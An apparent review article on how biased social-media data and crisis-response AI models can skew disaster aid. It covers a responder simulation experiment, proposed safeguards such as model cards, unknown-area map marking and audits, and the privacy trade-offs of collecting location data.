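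Volunteer mapping shows a similar pattern. Gevaert, Carman and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness and accountability of AI in disaster risk management*, note that volunteers tend to focus on places with past disasters, active local mappers or interest from development agencies. Many rural areas remain poorly mapped, which would also make it harder for geoparsing software to locate posts about them.

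Kraft and Usbeck (2022), in *The Ethical Risks of Analyzing Crisis Events on Social Media*, assert that attention on social media spreads to news media and governments and affects decisions about humanitarian aid, but they don't measure this effect. As an example, they give the argument that Twitter users gave more attention to the war in Ukraine in 2022 than to other wars.

### How experienced responders used biased data

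*On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management* used a simulated epidemic rather than social media data to test how biased data affects the allocation of help. In January 2020, 24 participants, 21 of them experienced in crisis management, formed three groups, each responsible for a fictional country. Analysts had two and a half hours to study the data and prepare maps. Decision-makers then joined them and had an hour to place a limited number of treatment centers.

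The researchers had split the infection figures for each country's worst-hit district among the analysts' files. In one country, this district had 310 cases, the most of any of the 14 districts. Each file contained only one month of its cases, so no file showed more than 160, which would have ranked the district fifth. The analysts could find the true total only by combining their files.

All three groups noticed that their files differed, but none corrected the problem. Each based its maps on one member's incomplete data. The analysts told the decision-makers that the data had limitations, but the groups still used it to place the treatment centers, with one decision-maker saying that indecision kills people.

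Participants then chose from a list of further datasets. On average, they picked 2.94 datasets that supported their earlier choice of priority district and 1.82 that opposed it. The difference was statistically significant in a sample of 17.

The experiment shows that experienced people can recognize a flaw in their data and still act on it. It had no comparison group with complete data, so it can't show how many treatment centers would have been placed elsewhere. Lee, Comes and colleagues (2026), in *Roadmap Toward Responsible AI in Crisis Resilience and Management*, warn against the widespread belief that responders will correct decisions based on flawed data as more information arrives.

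No study appears to have measured whether a crisis-response language model changed how much aid an area received or how quickly it arrived. Researchers infer the harm from skewed data, unequal model results and experiments. To measure it, they would need an independent estimate of need and records of which alerts responders saw, which they acted on and when help arrived. A simpler test would be to run an exercise in which only some dispatchers see the model's map, then compare where each group sends its crews.

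### Safeguards and who would carry them out

The main proposals rest mostly on argument, and few have been tested in trials. Lee and colleagues make six proposals, covering fairness, bias, transparency, accountability, cooperation and privacy. They drew on earlier research and on focus groups in June 2021 with 13 specialists from aid organizations, emergency agencies, companies and academia. Their roadmap urges developers to involve affected people, but none of the 13 took part as a disaster survivor. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals have not been tested in real crises.

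| Safeguard | Who would carry it out | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Documenting gaps in the data | Dataset creators and model developers | No test of whether it changes responders' decisions |
| Marking areas with too little data as unknown | Map designers and agencies | No test in a real disaster |
| Human review | Agency staff or an independent committee | Experts in the epidemic experiment noticed a flaw but did not correct it |
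| Local participation | Residents, volunteer groups and agencies | Supports the need for local knowledge, but not an effect on aid |
| Complaints and outside audits | Public officials, auditors and affected people | No test of whether they make aid fairer |

Kraft and Usbeck recommend documenting gaps with datasheets, which describe where data came from and whose experiences it represents. They also recommend model cards, which describe how developers trained and tested a model, what it is for and where it may fail. For example, a model card for a classifier trained on HumAID could show how few requests for help the training data contains from some disasters.

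A dispatcher is unlikely to read a model card during a flood. Lee and colleagues point out that people in fast-moving emergencies often have time only for simple aids, such as a confidence score or a data-quality warning, so the warning needs to appear on the map.

One safeguard is to mark areas with too little data as unknown. An ordinary map would show zero requests both for a district where none of 300 regular Twitter users had asked for help and for one where none of three had. If those users were a random sample of residents, the first result would rule out a request rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, but the second would rule out only a rate above 63%. The map should therefore mark the second district as unknown, and the first as well if its phone network has failed.

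Human review is easier before a disaster. Gevaert and colleagues describe a Red Cross and Red Crescent program that releases money when a forecast predicts a severe enough impact. A committee checks any AI model proposed for the forecast and considers whether a simpler system based on expert knowledge would be more suitable. Review during a disaster needs people with time to follow up on problems. When Purohit and colleagues surveyed the main barrier to using social media in emergency operations centers, a lack of staff or management support was the most common answer and accounted for 36% of responses.

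Local participation can correct outsiders' assumptions about what matters. Gevaert and colleagues cite research in which residents of different slum areas had very different views about which objects in drone images were sensitive, so an agency should consult people in each area. Kraft and Usbeck want developers to give disadvantaged groups more weight than their share of the population would give them, because those groups depend most on aid.

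Gevaert and colleagues use a definition of accountability in which an organization must explain its actions to a body that can question and judge it, and may face consequences. Lee and colleagues suggest clear legal liability, regular outside audits and the power to shut a system down. Households missing from the map would also need a way to complain without the internet, such as a phone line or staff at shelters. Otherwise, most complaints might come from the groups that already post the most.

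Kraft and Usbeck add that developers should consider abandoning a system if its ethical risks are unavoidable.

### Privacy and the need for better data

Auditors need to know who posted and from where, and rescuers need an exact address, but these details can also expose people when they are most vulnerable.

Under FEMA's 2016 notice, staff may record a person's name, address, phone number and physical condition when a life is at risk. The notice also allows the Department of Homeland Security to share these records with its immigration and law enforcement branches. Staff remove personal details from their reports after sending them to responders, which provides some protection.

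A person without legal immigration status might still decide posting an address is too risky. One county emergency planner told Purohit and colleagues that staff ask people on social media where they are, but people don't want to give the government their information. If fear of enforcement keeps some groups from posting, collecting more personal data could make the posts less representative, though researchers would need to measure how much.

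Deleting personal details also makes audits harder. Without locations, an auditor can't check whether FEMA passed on requests from rich and poor neighborhoods at the same rate. The agency could keep only the census tract and the outcome, but a single request from a small tract might still identify its sender. Hiding tracts with fewer than ten requests would protect that person but remove many of the areas the auditor most needs to examine.

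Kraft and Usbeck argue that others still need clear consent to use public posts, and question whether people who post a warning have agreed to let researchers extract coordinates from it. Users may withdraw consent, but removing their posts is hardly feasible once others have copied the dataset or trained models on it.

Lee and colleagues compare the problem to emergency medicine, where staff may share a patient's data if it helps the patient survive. This argument supports giving a rescue boat crew someone's address, but not keeping the address for years to train a model. They also note that people who depend on aid are rarely free to refuse to share their data. A voluntary survey after the disaster would avoid some of these problems and could include people who never posted.

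### Using imperfect posts beside other sources

Posts can reveal damage that other sources miss. The same county planner said that photos and videos showed many more flooded places than people had reported. A meteorologist valued videos because they show how deep the water is and whether it is entering homes. In *How social media data and analytics are informing disaster management research* (2026), a European Geosciences Union press release about the review by Gopal and colleagues, review co-author Bruce Malamud says that social media "does not replace official data or professional judgement" but can add information about local impacts and needs that would otherwise be missed.

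Dismissing imperfect information can also be deadly. Lee and colleagues describe how German officials discarded accurate flood forecasts in July 2021 because the predicted rainfall seemed unimaginable. This delayed evacuations and led to dozens of casualties.

Some objections to relying on posts are practical. Staff have to check the posts, and people now use many platforms, some of which are hard to search. One emergency manager told Purohit and colleagues that people's political views influence which platform they use, so monitoring only one could introduce another bias. Gevaert and colleagues warn that excitement about AI can draw money and attention away from more suitable methods.

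An agency could use posts to add places to check, without ruling out places that have no posts. When crews are scarce, this rule still favors well-connected areas, because each site added by a post can delay a visit elsewhere. To offset this, an agency with ten boats could send eight to reported emergencies and keep two to check low-lying or damaged areas that had sent no reports. If crews recorded how many people they found in each kind of area, the agency could adjust the split during the next flood.
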